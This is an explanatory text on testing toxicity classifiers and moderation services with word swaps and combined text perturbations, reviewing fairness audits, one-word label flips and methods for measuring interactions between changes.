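Even a swap that seems to change only one thing can change others. Researchers often test for bias by replacing one first name with another. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) point out that names associated with different races, ethnicities and genders also differ in how common they are and how many tokens (pieces) a language model splits them into. They swapped names in tests of models that reason about everyday social situations, measuring each factor while controlling for the others. Demographic associations and token counts both affected the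 models. When a model treats two names differently, how it splits them into tokens may be part of the reason.

The ideal is easy to state. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) asks how quickly a company would answer a complaint if the complaint were polite but its topic, sentiment and everything else stayed the same. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, turn this into a definition. They divide a text into the feature of interest, a, and the rest of the text, r. Their outcome is a reader's reaction, but the definition works equally well with a classifier's score f:

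isolated effect = E_r [ f(a = 1, r) − f(a = 0, r) ]

Here a is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if not, and E_r is the average over many versions of the rest of the text, r. Both terms contain the same r. Comparing texts that have the feature with texts that don't gives a different quantity, because the rest of the text differs too. In Lin and colleagues' example, humorous film scripts also tend to be more optimistic, so comparing them with other scripts mixes the effects of humour and optimism. A tester who writes the same text with and without the feature avoids this problem, but a single pair covers only one value of r in the average.

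One way to check whether r has stayed the same is to undo the edit piece by piece. A piece was a second change if the text still makes sense and still contains the requested change after that piece is restored to its original wording. GYC's change from "beautiful London" to "majestic downtown Chicago" fails this check because "beautiful" could have stayed. Changing "Norlanders ruined this town" to "Norlanders did not ruin this town" passes because the verb cannot go back to "ruined" after "did not", so all three word edits belong to the negation.

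The check also helps with less obvious negations. "It is not only Norlanders who are ruining this town" contains a negation but is still abusive. Removing "only" leaves a sensible sentence that is still negated, so "only" is a second change that reverses the effect of the first. A tester who asks for "a negation" without saying what it should deny can get either sentence.

#### A group mentioned several times

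If a comment names the Norlanders three times, replacing all three mentions is still a single perturbation. Replacing only one would produce a comment about two groups. Wording that depends on the group may also have to change. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", which differ in two words but only one feature.

Sometimes changing the dependent wording also changes a second feature. One comment in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* argues that headscarves are a cultural choice, since otherwise no Muslim woman would go without one. A language model rewrote it to be about yarmulkes and Jewish men. It could hardly change the religion without changing the garment, and since mostly men wear yarmulkes, the gender had to change too. The rewrite reads well, but if a detector scores it differently from the original, the tester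 can't tell whether religion or gender was responsible, so the rewrite is safer to count as a compound case.

Substituting one group term for another can also distort a comment that mentions both groups. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) replaced "muslim" with "christian" in a comment accusing the Muslim world of cheating Christians, so that it accused the Christian world of cheating Christians. Garg and colleagues' definition avoids this by swapping the two words, although this also swaps the accused and the victims. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) notes that researchers had mostly validated such methods on short texts or texts with one sensitive word, and proposes changing several sensitive words at once. If those words refer to different attributes, such as a religion and a disability, the result is a compound perturbation.

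#### A group implied but never named

Suppose a comment complains about headscarves and never mentions Muslims. The tester can change the group only by changing the garment, so no version of the comment differs in the group alone. Lin and colleagues' definition excludes such cases by requiring overlap, which means that the rest of the text must leave both values of the feature possible. Here that condition nearly fails, because the word "headscarves" largely settles which group the comment is about. The tester can still replace "headscarves" and report how the detector responds to that word, but should not report the result as the effect of changing the group alone.

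### Word-list swaps and counterfactual token fairness

Changing the group mentioned is the most studied single perturbation, and the usual method is a list of interchangeable words. Garg and colleagues call the property it tests counterfactual token fairness. For a list of identity words A, the set of altered texts Φ(x) contains every version of the text x in which one word from the list has changed places with another. The counterfactual token fairness gap is the average size of the resulting score differences:

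gap(x) = (1/|Φ(x)|) Σ |f(x) − f(x′)|, summed over all x′ in Φ(x)

The scores Garg and colleagues published for five short sentences show how it works. The gaps below follow from the formula if the list contains only these five words.

| Sentence | Toxicity score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.35 |
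| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The first sentence has by far the largest gap, as it should. But "Some people are straight", which the classifier scores correctly, has a larger gap than "Some people are Muslim", which it scores much too high. The gap measures how unequally a classifier treats the versions of a sentence, so a correct score can have a large gap because the scores of the other versions are wrong.

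A model can also treat two sentences equally and be wrong about both. Garg and colleagues trained one model on text in which a generic marker replaced every listed identity word. Its gap on those words is zero by construction, so it passes every test that swaps one listed word for another. Yet it scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61, and would flag both at a threshold of 0.5.

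For the original classifier, the average gap was 0.14 on harmless comments from an internet forum and 0.24 on toxic ones. The larger figure is harder to interpret because the second premise is weaker for toxic comments. If a comment is toxic because it repeats a stereotype about one group, most swaps remove the reason for the label, and the score should change. A harmless comment usually stays harmless whichever group it names, so Garg and colleagues concentrated on harmless comments of at most ten tokens. There are exceptions, and they give the example of "black power" becoming "white power".

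Word lists have two further weaknesses. Many identity words have other meanings, so a program that replaces "straight" will also change "a straight answer". A list also contains only the words that its compilers thought of.

### Rewriting comments about Islam

*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, by Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues at Google, tested how well different methods can remove a group from real comments. They took 200 comments that referred to Islam from Civil Comments, a collection of comments posted on news sites. Each was 10 to 45 words long. At least 80% of the collection's original annotators had agreed that it mentioned Islam, and at most 10% had found it toxic. The task was to remove every reference to Islam while keeping the label and as much of the meaning as possible. Four methods attempted it:

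- Deletion removed every word on a list of terms related to Islam.
- Substitution replaced each of those words with a Christian equivalent where one existed.
- Polyjuice, the generator trained on pairs of edited sentences, rewrote the comment, in half of its attempts with the listed words blanked out.
- LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, received a few examples of rewriting and the instruction "make this not about Muslims".

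Polyjuice and LaMDA each generated up to 16 candidate rewrites per comment. A program discarded those that differed too much from the original or still seemed to mention Islam, and kept the best of the rest, which left 753 rewrites. Three of the authors rated these without knowing which method had produced each one. A good rewrite had to be fluent, contain no reference to Islam, warrant the same label as the original, and score at least 2 out of 4 for similarity of meaning.

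| Method | Rewrites | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Same label | Good overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 200 | 46.6% | 87.6% | 99.5% | 33.0% |
| Substitution | 200 | 96.5% | 88.7% | 100.0% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 162 | 71.2% | 15.4% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| LaMDA | 191 | 95.7% | 71.1% | 96.3% | 62.3% |

A similarity score of 2 allows small additions or a change to another topic, which is too loose for isolating one feature. With a minimum score of 3, which allows only replacement by a similar or neutral word, LaMDA's success rate falls to 39.3%, while substitution's barely changes, at 84.0%.

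#### Why simple methods need easy texts

Deletion works when the listed word is an adjective the sentence doesn't need, as in "the Muslim woman". It fails when the sentence needs the word. For example, one commenter complained that an article had never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim", and deletion left three empty pairs of quotation marks. Substitution also produced good rewrites of 65 of the 66 comments on which deletion succeeded.

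Substitution also did well on the other 134 comments, producing about 104 good rewrites. It needs a matching word, and most terms related to Islam have a Christian counterpart. Matches are harder to find for other groups. In a second experiment, substitution succeeded on 16 of 20 comments about Islam, 10 of 20 about Judaism, 10 of 20 about sexual orientation and 7 of 20 about transgender people. LaMDA did about as well as substitution on the last three topics. Fryer and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes partly from how people refer to majorities. People write "transgender athletes" but simply "athletes" for everyone else, so readers can still tell that a comment about "cisgender athletes" concerns transgender issues.

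A language model can replace references that no simple list would match. In a comment about the JPFO (Jews for the Preservation of Firearms), LaMDA changed both the abbreviation and the full name to those of the National Rifle Association. Its main weakness was in ranking its rewrites. Across the four topics, about 48% of the top-ranked rewrites were good. One annotator checked the lower-ranked rewrites for comments whose top-ranked rewrite had failed, and found a plausible one for just over half of those comments. Using those rewrites would have raised the success rate to 75%.

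#### How the scores changed

Fryer and colleagues then scored the comments and their good rewrites with Perspective, a free toxicity-scoring service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The average score fell by 0.08 after substitution, 0.15 after rewriting by LaMDA and 0.17 after deletion. Since the annotators had judged that the label should stay the same, these drops are evidence that references to Islam had raised the scores of harmless comments.

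The three averages measure different things, though. Substitution changes which religion a comment mentions, while deletion usually removes any mention of religion. Fryer and colleagues suspect that Perspective reacts to religion in general as well as to Islam in particular, which would explain the smaller fall after substitution. The averages also come from different comments, since deletion succeeded on only 66, most of them easy. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to compare each original comment with both a version about Christianity and a version that mentions no religion.

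The annotators were familiar with the groups concerned, but Fryer and colleagues note that all three were white citizens of Western countries, which may have affected which replacements they considered neutral.

### Perspective's closure

Perspective is still running in early December 2026 and will stay active until December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and will not help users move to another tool.

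The closure affects a great deal of research. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service. They also explain that measurements were hard to repeat even while Perspective was available, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions or keeping a public record of changes. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a well-known set of prompts in 2023, 49% fewer were labelled toxic than before.

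For the third premise, this means that a tester must score the seed and the altered text at the same time. If weeks pass between the two scores, an update to the model can look like an effect of the perturbation. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation did not mention. Any change after that point would not have affected the score, so the service would have passed every invariance test there without processing the altered words.

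*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* comes with Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that researchers can still study the service after it shuts down. They will be able to look up the score of a text in that collection but not to change the text and score the new version. This means they will not be able to repeat Fryer and colleagues' experiment on Perspective.

### An audit of commercial moderation services

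Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, in *Watching the Watchers*, a 2024 workshop paper, audited the moderation services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. They first measured ordinary error rates. On 50,000 human-written comments, half of them toxic, the services differed widely:

| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% |
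| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% |

The auditors suspect Amazon trained its service on these comments, so its good result may be misleading. On ToxiGen, a set of AI-written texts in which most of the hate is implicit, Amazon missed 52% and Microsoft 64%.

Error rates can differ between groups simply because the comments about one group are harder to judge. The auditors therefore also used *perturbation sensitivity analysis*, which changes only the group named in a sentence. They drew up 34 pairs of terms, each with one term for a marginalised group and one for a dominant group, and subtracted the marginalised version's score from the dominant version's. A negative result means that the version naming the marginalised group scored higher. In *Lost in Moderation*, a longer account of the audit that adds Perspective as a fifth service, "Being Muslim is fun" scores 0.42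 on average and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36, a difference of −0.06.

The auditors applied the pairs to template sentences, which gave 25,738 comparisons, and to longer sentences from an existing dataset, which gave another 9,190. Most marginalised groups scored higher than their dominant counterparts, but the differences were often small. The strongest and most consistent bias was against LGBTQ people. It appeared in every service and every sample, but its size depended heavily on the word, with an average difference of −0.24 for "gay" and only −0.05 for the broader label. Terms for Latino and Asian people raised scores little, and the Latino terms often scored lower than their white counterparts.

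The auditors explicitly assumed that the two versions of a sentence are equally neutral and that the group's name does not combine with the rest of the sentence to produce a special meaning, such as a stereotype. These assumptions correspond roughly to the first two premises, and the audit satisfies them better in some places than in others.

Some word pairs change more than the group. The list pairs "arabic", which refers to a language or culture, with "christian". It also pairs "latino" with "white man" and "latinx" with "white person", which adds a noun to the version naming the dominant group. The favourable result for Latino people could therefore be partly due to the phrase "white man". The auditors attribute the result to training data that contained too little hate speech against Latino people for the services to learn the association.

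The large totals also cover less variety than they suggest. The 25,738 template comparisons come from 1,514 sentences, about five words long on average, each repeated with 17 identity terms. In the other set, 85% of the sentences were hateful, and these are the ones for which equal scores are hardest to justify. By the published proportions, about 1,400 harmless pairs remain, of which roughly 120 concern Muslims and 11 concern Latino people. (*Watching the Watchers* gives the source of this second set as MegaSpeech, which is partly AI-generated, whereas *Lost in Moderation* gives it as HateXplain, which people wrote.)

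The measure can also understate bias. Scores cannot rise above 1, so when the rest of a sentence is already plainly hateful, the name of the group can raise the score only slightly. The auditors did find smaller differences on hateful sentences. And because they averaged signed differences, a service that scores sentences about a group too high in some cases and too low in others could end up with an average near zero. Garg and colleagues' gap uses absolute differences, which prevents this cancellation but doesn't show which group does worse.

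Google's service often flagged harmless comments about Muslims even though the swaps revealed no large bias against them, so passing this test doesn't rule out frequent errors on comments about a group. The auditors suspect that the service was reacting to other words that tend to appear in such comments, or to paraphrases of the group's name. It may also have scored nearly everything so high that the swaps could make little difference. On one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

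Word swaps can't detect errors on groups that a text describes but doesn't name. *Lost in Moderation* examined a sample of the hateful texts that the services had missed and attributed between 8% and 15% of each service's misses to an unfamiliar description of the group. A tester could check for this weakness with a different single perturbation, replacing the group's usual name with a description. The label should stay the same.

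### How often one replaced word flips a classifier

The studies of group names choose a feature first and then look for failures. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, asked more broadly how often any one-word replacement can change a classifier's label. They tested two BERT classifiers, one that sorts news by topic and one that judges film reviews, by putting every word in a vocabulary of about 30,000 into every position of every text they tested. This took 197 hours on a graphics processor for the news classifier and 115 for the film review classifier.

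They summarised the results with two measures. The flip capability of a word w, written κ(w), is the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when w replaces at least one of their words. The robustness of a classifier, ρ, is the share of all text–word pairs for which no position produces a flip. The two are related by

ρ = 1 − (average of κ(w) over all words)

Robustness was 90.9% for the news classifier and 83.8% for the film classifier, so an average word could flip 9.1% of news texts and 16.2% of film reviews. The effect was spread across the vocabulary, 95% of which could flip at least 6.5% of the news texts and 12.4% of the reviews. The most powerful 0.1% of words could flip as much as 38.7% of the news texts and 49.4% of the reviews. For a hate speech classifier, Xu and colleagues used a faster search that can miss some flips. They found that an average word could flip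 at least 27% of the texts, the highest share among the four datasets they tried.

In these figures, a word counts as successful if it flips the label in any position, and a news text of average length has 43 positions. A random word in a random position would flip fewer texts. More importantly, the figures include replacements that change the meaning, such as "dull" for "brilliant" in a film review, where the classifier *should* change its label.

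In a second experiment, which comes closer to measuring failures, Xu and colleagues searched for one-word replacements that flipped the classifier's prediction while keeping the text fluent and similar to the original. They found one for 82.7% of the news texts and 93.5% of the film reviews that BERT had classified correctly. Human annotators judged that the original label still applied in 87% of the news examples and 93% of the film examples. If the checked examples are typical, replacing one word can cause a real error on about 72% of those news texts and 87% of those reviews. The search also succeeded on 92.1% of the hate-speech texts, but Xu and colleagues report no human check of those labels.

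The classifiers are old and fairly small, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the moderation models of 2026 perform. But the study shows that a classifier can score high on held-out texts and still make errors on one-word variants of most of them. The hate-speech classifier was 94.5% accurate on its test data.

Changing one word in a text doesn't show which linguistic features a classifier mishandles, because a single word is not a linguistic feature. Xu and colleagues noticed that inserting "online" into business stories repeatedly made a classifier label them as technology news. Other technology-related words may not have this effect, so a tester would need further cases, chosen in advance, before concluding that the classifier relies too much on such words.

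### From one failure to a general claim

Even when all three premises hold, a failure shows the effect of a change in only one text, and the same change may be harmless in others. In Lin and colleagues' terms, the tester has measured the effect for one r, and a general claim about the feature requires measuring it for many. Similarly, a detector that passes a swap in 20 randomly chosen texts could still fail it in up to about 14% of such texts, at the 95% confidence level.

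A failure also doesn't reveal its cause inside the model. Naming the Norlanders in a sentence might raise a detector's score for at least three reasons. The detector's training data may have contained many abusive comments about them, the name may be rare, or the model may split it into unusual pieces. All three would produce the same result on the original pair. More single changes can narrow down the cause, for example by comparing the Norlanders with an equally rare name that has the same number of tokens, which is essentially what An and Rudinger did with first names. To narrow it down further, researchers usually need access to the model or its training data, which commercial services seldom give. Jigsaw disclosed more about Perspective than most providers do about their services, but researchers could still only measure its biases, not explain them.

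A classifier that passes a test of each change separately may still fail when the changes are combined. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.7 gives "Norlanders are ruining this town" a score of 0.91. Changing "ruining" to "wrecking" lowers the score to 0.80, and changing "Norlanders" to "people from Norland" lowers it to 0.78. The detector flags both versions, so it passes both tests, but it could still miss "People from Norland are wrecking this town".

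## Combining several changes

"People from Norland are wrecking this town" combines two changes that are each either present or absent. Other changes vary in degree. For example, a tester can put one typo into a comment or five. To describe a combination exactly, the tester gives each perturbation a severity level, with 0 meaning absent. The list of levels is called a configuration, and the number of nonzero levels is its order. If the perturbations are synonyms, typos, contractions and punctuation, the configuration (2, 1, 0, 0) means two words replaced with synonyms and one typo, so its order is two. Five typos with no other changes is (0, 5, 0, 0), which has order one.

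### How many configurations there are

Multiplying the numbers of levels gives the number of configurations. Four perturbations with six levels each, from 0 to 5, make 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296. Very few of these are single changes:

| Order | Choices of perturbations | Choices of severity | Configurations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the seed) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 25 | 150 | 11.6% |
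| 3 | 4 | 125 | 500 | 38.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 625 | 625 | 48.2% |

With 1,000 seeds, testing every configuration takes about 1.3 million classifier outputs. For larger collections of perturbations, testing every configuration is infeasible. *perturber* (2026) describes a software library of 68 perturbations, which can form 2,278 pairs and 50,116 triples before any severity levels are chosen. The library applies one perturbation per call and gives each a fixed definition. Without shared definitions, two studies can report results for the same configuration but have tested different texts, because "typos" may mean different edits in each.

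The order of the changes can matter too. Suppose one program replaces words with synonyms from a thesaurus and another adds typos. If the thesaurus program runs first, "ruining" becomes "wrecking" and then perhaps "wrekcing". If the typo program runs first, "ruining" becomes "ruinign", and the thesaurus program doesn't change it because the misspelled word isn't in the thesaurus. Order can also affect meaning. Adding "all" to "Norlanders are ruining this town" and then negating the whole sentence gives "Not all Norlanders are ruining this town". Negating the sentence first and then extending the negation to all Norlanders gives "No Norlanders are ruining this town", which is a stronger claim.

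In *TestifAI*, a framework for testing image and text classifiers on combined changes, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) calculate how many more configurations there are when the order of the changes matters. Three perturbations with six levels each make 216 configurations if order is ignored, but 916 if each order counts separately. With four perturbations, the number rises from 1,296 to 18,321. Testers therefore usually apply perturbations in one fixed order. Tailor's chained edits mostly avoid the problem because the model writes the text only once, after all the operations.

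### Covering arrays

Testers of ordinary software have long faced the same growth in numbers. One of their answers is the covering array, a small set of tests in which every pair of levels of every two factors occurs at least once. Here is one for three changes to the Norlander seed that are each present or absent:

| Test | New verb | Group described, not named | Typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
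| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four possibilities (no–no, no–yes, yes–no and yes–yes), so four tests cover every pair, whereas full testing would take eight. For four perturbations with six levels each, full testing would take 1,296 tests, but 49 are enough to cover every pair. At least 36 are needed, because any two perturbations have 36 pairs of levels.

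Arif and colleagues explain that the method assumes most failures result from only a few factors occurring together. The array above would miss a failure that needs all three changes. A more serious drawback for classifier testing is that this array contains no single changes, so the tester can't tell whether the new verb, the description or the two together caused a failure on test 4. The tester can add the single changes, which in this small example brings the total to seven of the eight possible tests. With four perturbations at six levels each, an array and all 20 single changes still come to fewer than 70 of the 1,296 possible tests.

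### Three yardsticks for "worse together"

After running the tests, the tester has to decide whether the classifier did worse on a combination of changes than its results on the individual changes would suggest. Researchers use several standards for this, which can lead to different conclusions.

The simplest comparison subtracts the lowest success rate under any single change from the success rate under the combination. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, calls the result the weakest-single gap and warns that a negative gap does not by itself establish an interaction, because each change brings its own failures. If one change makes a detector fail on 10% of seeds and another makes it fail on a different 20%, its success rate under the combination can fall to 70% just because both sets of seeds fail.

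A stricter standard is the product of the single pass rates. If seeds fail changes A and B independently, and the combination fails exactly the seeds that fail at least one of them, the combined pass rate equals this product. With single rates of 90% and 80%, the product is 72%, so the combined rate can be lower than both single rates without any interaction.

The product of the single-change accuracies is a valid prediction only for seeds that the classifier labels correctly before any change. Arif and colleagues multiply accuracies on all texts, which counts the original errors more than once. If a classifier is 91.2% accurate and each of two changes leaves its accuracy unchanged, the product is 83.2%, even if accuracy under both changes together is still 91.2%. Dividing the product by the original accuracy corrects this.

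The third yardstick uses scores and asks whether change A has the same effect on a text that already contains change B as on the seed. For a seed x, the difference of differences is

I = [f(x_AB) − f(x_B)] − [f(x_A) − f(x)]

where x_A and x_B contain one change each and x_AB contains both. If I is zero, the effects simply add up. In the Norlander example, "wrecking" lowered the seed's score of 0.91 by 0.11 and "people from Norland" lowered it by 0.13, so with I = 0 the combination scores 0.67. That is below the threshold of 0.7, so the detector misses the combined text, although its score is exactly what the parts predict. A combination-only failure therefore does not require an interaction between the changes. Two small effects in the same direction are enough when a threshold lies just below them.

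The answer also depends on the scale. Many classifiers add up evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), then convert the total to a score between 0 and 1. If the two effects add up on the log-odds scale, the combined text scores 0.58 instead of 0.67. A tester who observes 0.67 would therefore find no interaction on the 0-to-1 scale, but would conclude from the log-odds that the two changes partly offset each other. It is best to choose the scale before looking at the results, and to report all four scores so that others can recalculate the interaction on a different scale.

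### Why results must be paired by seed

Pass rates can match the product exactly while many individual seeds behave in ways that the single changes did not predict. Take 1,000 seeds that a classifier labels correctly. It fails 100 of them after change A and 200 after change B, and 50 seeds are in both groups. So 250 seeds fail at least one single change and 750 pass both. Now suppose the tester applies both changes to every seed and gets these results:

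| Result on the single changes | Seeds | Pass the combination | Fail the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both | 750 | 690 | 60 |
| Fail A, B or both | 250 | 30 | 220 |
| All seeds | 1,000 | 720 | 280 |

The combined pass rate is 72%, exactly the product of the separate pass rates (0.9 × 0.8), so this comparison shows no interaction between the changes. Yet the classifier has 60 combination-only failures, on seeds where it passed each change separately, and 30 cancelled failures, on seeds where it failed a change on its own but passed the combination.

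When one change hides a failure caused by another, the failure is easy to overlook because the combined result is right. Suppose a detector correctly ignores "Sudlanders live in this town" but wrongly flags the same sentence about Norlanders. If a tester replaces "Sudlanders" with a misspelling of "Norlanders", the detector may not recognise the name and may leave the comment unflagged. It then passes the combined test only because of the typo, and a tester who ran only that test would miss the bias.

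In the worked example, the two kinds of surprise partly offset each other:

passes on the combination = passes on both single changes − combination-only failures + cancelled failures

or 720 = 750 − 60 + 30. The first number on the right is unknown to anyone who has only the pass rates, since it depends on how far the failures of A and B overlap. Rates of 90%, 80% and 72% would also fit a classifier with no combination-only failures at all. This happens if 20 seeds fail both changes and the combination fails exactly the 280 that fail at least one. At the other extreme, all 280 failures on the combination could be combination-only. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to run four versions of each seed (unchanged, with A, with B and with both) and compare the results seed by seed.

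Pass rates alone are conclusive in one case. If a classifier fails more seeds on the combination than on A and B added together, some of those failures must occur only on the combination. In the example, the classifier would have to fail more than 300 seeds on the combination. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports results this extreme. One robot-control model completed 69.6% of its attempts under one change and 94.2% under another, but only 12.5% under both. Even if the failures under the two changes never overlapped, the model would have passed under each change separately on 63.8% of attempts. Provided that the attempts match one to one, at least 51% of them were combination-only failures. However, changing a robot's surroundings is very different from changing a sentence, and the published results for text are much less extreme.

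### Early results from TextFlint

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a toolkit for altering test data and an early comparison of single and combined changes to text. In one experiment, ten models had to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. The researchers replaced those names with ones outside the models' vocabulary, added common misspellings, or did both. In another, eight models judged whether one sentence follows from another after the researchers changed numbers, replaced words with synonyms, or did both.

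The table gives average scores out of 100, using accuracy for sentence pairs and F1 for names. F1 falls when a model misses names or marks text wrongly. The product column multiplies the shares of the original score that the models kept after each single change.

| Task | First change | Second change | Product predicts | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking names | 64.3 (unfamiliar names) | 77.7 (misspellings) | 54.7 | 58.7 |
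| Sentence pairs | 50.6 (numbers) | 80.7 (synonyms) | 46.8 | 48.3 |

Scores were lower on both combinations than on either change alone, so Gui and colleagues recommended combined changes as a harder test. Both scores were still slightly higher than the product implies. The product is only a rough guide here because F1 is not a pass rate, but the averages give no reason to suspect that the changes made each other's effects worse.

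Gui and colleagues say that one model, TENER, had a combined drop of 45.56 points, more than the sum of its separate drops, 20.18 and 11.03. By the reasoning above, that would be strong evidence of new failures. But 20.18 seems to be a copying error. The paper's main results for the same task give TENER a drop of 35.68 on unfamiliar names and list 20.18 for a different model, Pooled-Flair. With the figure from the main results, TENER's separate drops add up to 46.71, which is more than the combined drop. None of the other nine models had a combined drop larger than the sum of its separate drops either.

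### Paired results when two identity terms change

TextFlint's published averages don't show how many failures were new. In *HINTER*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) compared single and combined changes to the same seed text. Their tool finds words about race, gender or body in a text and replaces one of them, or two from different categories, with alternatives from a word list. The classifier's output should stay the same. They tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and 16 smaller models on legal documents, and also tested the two larger models on film reviews.

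The output changed in 14.6% of the combined cases. Of these failures, 16.6% were combination-only, which Souani and colleagues call hidden. They make up about 2.4% of all combined cases. These figures include a task in which a document can have several of 100 possible labels, and any change in its list of labels counted as a failure. On that task, GPT-3.5's output changed in 91% of the combined cases. Classifying film reviews, which uses only two labels, is closer to what an abuse detector does. On the reviews, 5.4% of the combined cases failed and 28% of those failures were combination-only, or about 1.5% of the combined film-review cases.

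In one published example, a review contains the phrases "people who make the world laugh" and "British moviegoers". GPT-3.5 classified it as negative. Changing only "people" to "trans women", or only "British" to "Pakistani", did not change the label, but changing both made it positive.

Failures that disappear when changes are combined seem to be about as common as failures that appear only in combination. Across the study, 17.0% of the combinations that failed (57,160 of 336,348) included no single change that failed on its own, and 16.6% of the single changes that failed (11,705 of 70,630) were not part of any failing combination. Souani and colleagues stress that testing single changes misses five times as many failing cases as testing combinations does, but this is mostly because there are almost five times as many failing combinations to miss. Each kind of test misses about a sixth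 of the failures the other finds, so neither can replace the other. The count of 11,705 probably understates cancelled failures, because it excludes single changes that fail in some combinations but pass in others.

The study also illustrates the problem with unpaired comparisons. GPT-3.5 failed 21.7% of the single-change tests and 17.3% of the combined ones, but the two rates come from different sets of texts because a combined test needs a seed that mentions two of the three categories. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that a second change makes the task easier.

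Some of the failures may come from faulty tests. The tool keeps an altered text only if its grammatical structure matches the seed's, and combined changes failed this check more often. But matching grammar doesn't guarantee a sensible change. In another published example, the tool turned "so funny and cute", said of the cartoon film *The Aristocats*, into "so funny and manly". The edit changed praise for a film rather than a description of a person's body.

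### Predicting large combinations from small ones

If changes combine in a regular way, a tester can run the small combinations and calculate the rest. TestifAI does this in four steps:

1. The tester chooses the perturbations and their severity levels.
2. The software runs every configuration with at most two active perturbations.
3. It trains a random forest, a model that averages the answers of many decision trees, to predict from a configuration's levels whether the classifier will label a text correctly.
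4. The forest estimates the classifier's accuracy for every configuration with three or more active perturbations.

With three perturbations at six levels each, the software runs 91 configurations and predicts the other 125, which reduces the number of runs by 58%. With four perturbations, it runs 171 and predicts 1,125.

If the perturbations acted independently, even the pairs would be unnecessary, because the tester could multiply the results of the single changes. Arif and colleagues propose checking this with a chi-squared test, which compares the accuracy r that the product predicts with the accuracy r̂ observed on N texts:

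χ² = Σ (r̂ − r)² / [ r(1 − r)/N ]

The sum runs over the configurations in the comparison, and a large total is evidence against independence. The paper describes the test but reports no results from it.

The test is misleading in the worked example. The product and the observed pass rate are both 0.72, so the statistic is 0 and the changes look independent, even though the combined results for 90 seeds could not be predicted from the single-change results. Suppose instead that the combination had failed exactly the 250 seeds that fail at least one single change. Every combined result would then be predictable from the single-change results, but the pass rate would be 0.75 and the statistic 4.46, above the usual cut-off of 3.84 for one comparison. The test would reject independence only because the failures of A and B overlap more than they would by chance, as they do whenever some seeds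 are harder than others, which is nearly always the case.

The random forest doesn't assume independence. Arif and colleagues tried it on four image tasks and one text task, in which RoBERTa decides whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. RoBERTa was right on 91.2% of 1,000 unaltered pairs. The main experiment used synonyms, typos and contractions, and the severity level set the number of edits. All 216 estimates for the Quora pairs were within 0.05 of the true accuracy, but 91 of those configurations were in the forest's training data. Running all 216 configurations in full took about 47 hours.

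Across the five tasks, third- and fourth-order estimates had an aggregate error of less than 7%. They were less reliable for severe combinations. When all three perturbations were at level 3 or higher, the largest error was 0.109.

These results are useful to a tester who wants to know roughly how accuracy will hold up in messy text, but they are weaker evidence about interactions. Arif and colleagues suggest that the easier tasks were those where the classifier responded steadily to combined changes. Some of those changes may have had little or no effect, and accuracy is easy to predict when it hardly moves. Their forest did better than one trained on randomly chosen configurations, but they did not compare it with simply multiplying the single-change results. So it is unclear how much the forest learned about pairs beyond what could be predicted from the single changes. And because the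 forest predicts an accuracy for each configuration, it can't identify the seeds on which a classifier passes each change alone but fails the combination.

### Searching for severe failures in faithful texts

A drop in accuracy means little if the altered text is unreadable. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) therefore look for configurations that lower accuracy a lot while keeping the text close to its seed. On the Quora pairs, they measure fidelity to the seed with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters, and BERT-F1, which compares word embeddings.

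No configuration is best on both accuracy drop and fidelity, so the aim is to find the set of best trade-offs, called the Pareto front. A configuration belongs to this set if no other is at least as good on both measures and better on one. TESTNAV searches for the set with an evolutionary algorithm that starts from 110 random configurations. In each round, it creates new configurations by mixing the severity levels of existing ones and adjusting them slightly, then keeps the 110 best trade-offs found so far. Among equally good candidates, it prefers those that differ most from the rest.

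To check the search, the researchers also ran all 1,296 configurations of synonyms, typos, contractions and punctuation. The true fronts for the Quora pairs therefore don't depend on how well TESTNAV searches:

| Order | Configurations | On the front (chrF) | On the front (BERT-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 150 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 500 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 625 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 1,295 | 13 | 12 |

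Eleven of the 13 best trade-offs measured by chrF combine two or more changes, as do 10 of the 12 measured by BERT-F1, so testing only single changes would miss most of the best trade-offs. Most of these combinations use exactly two changes.

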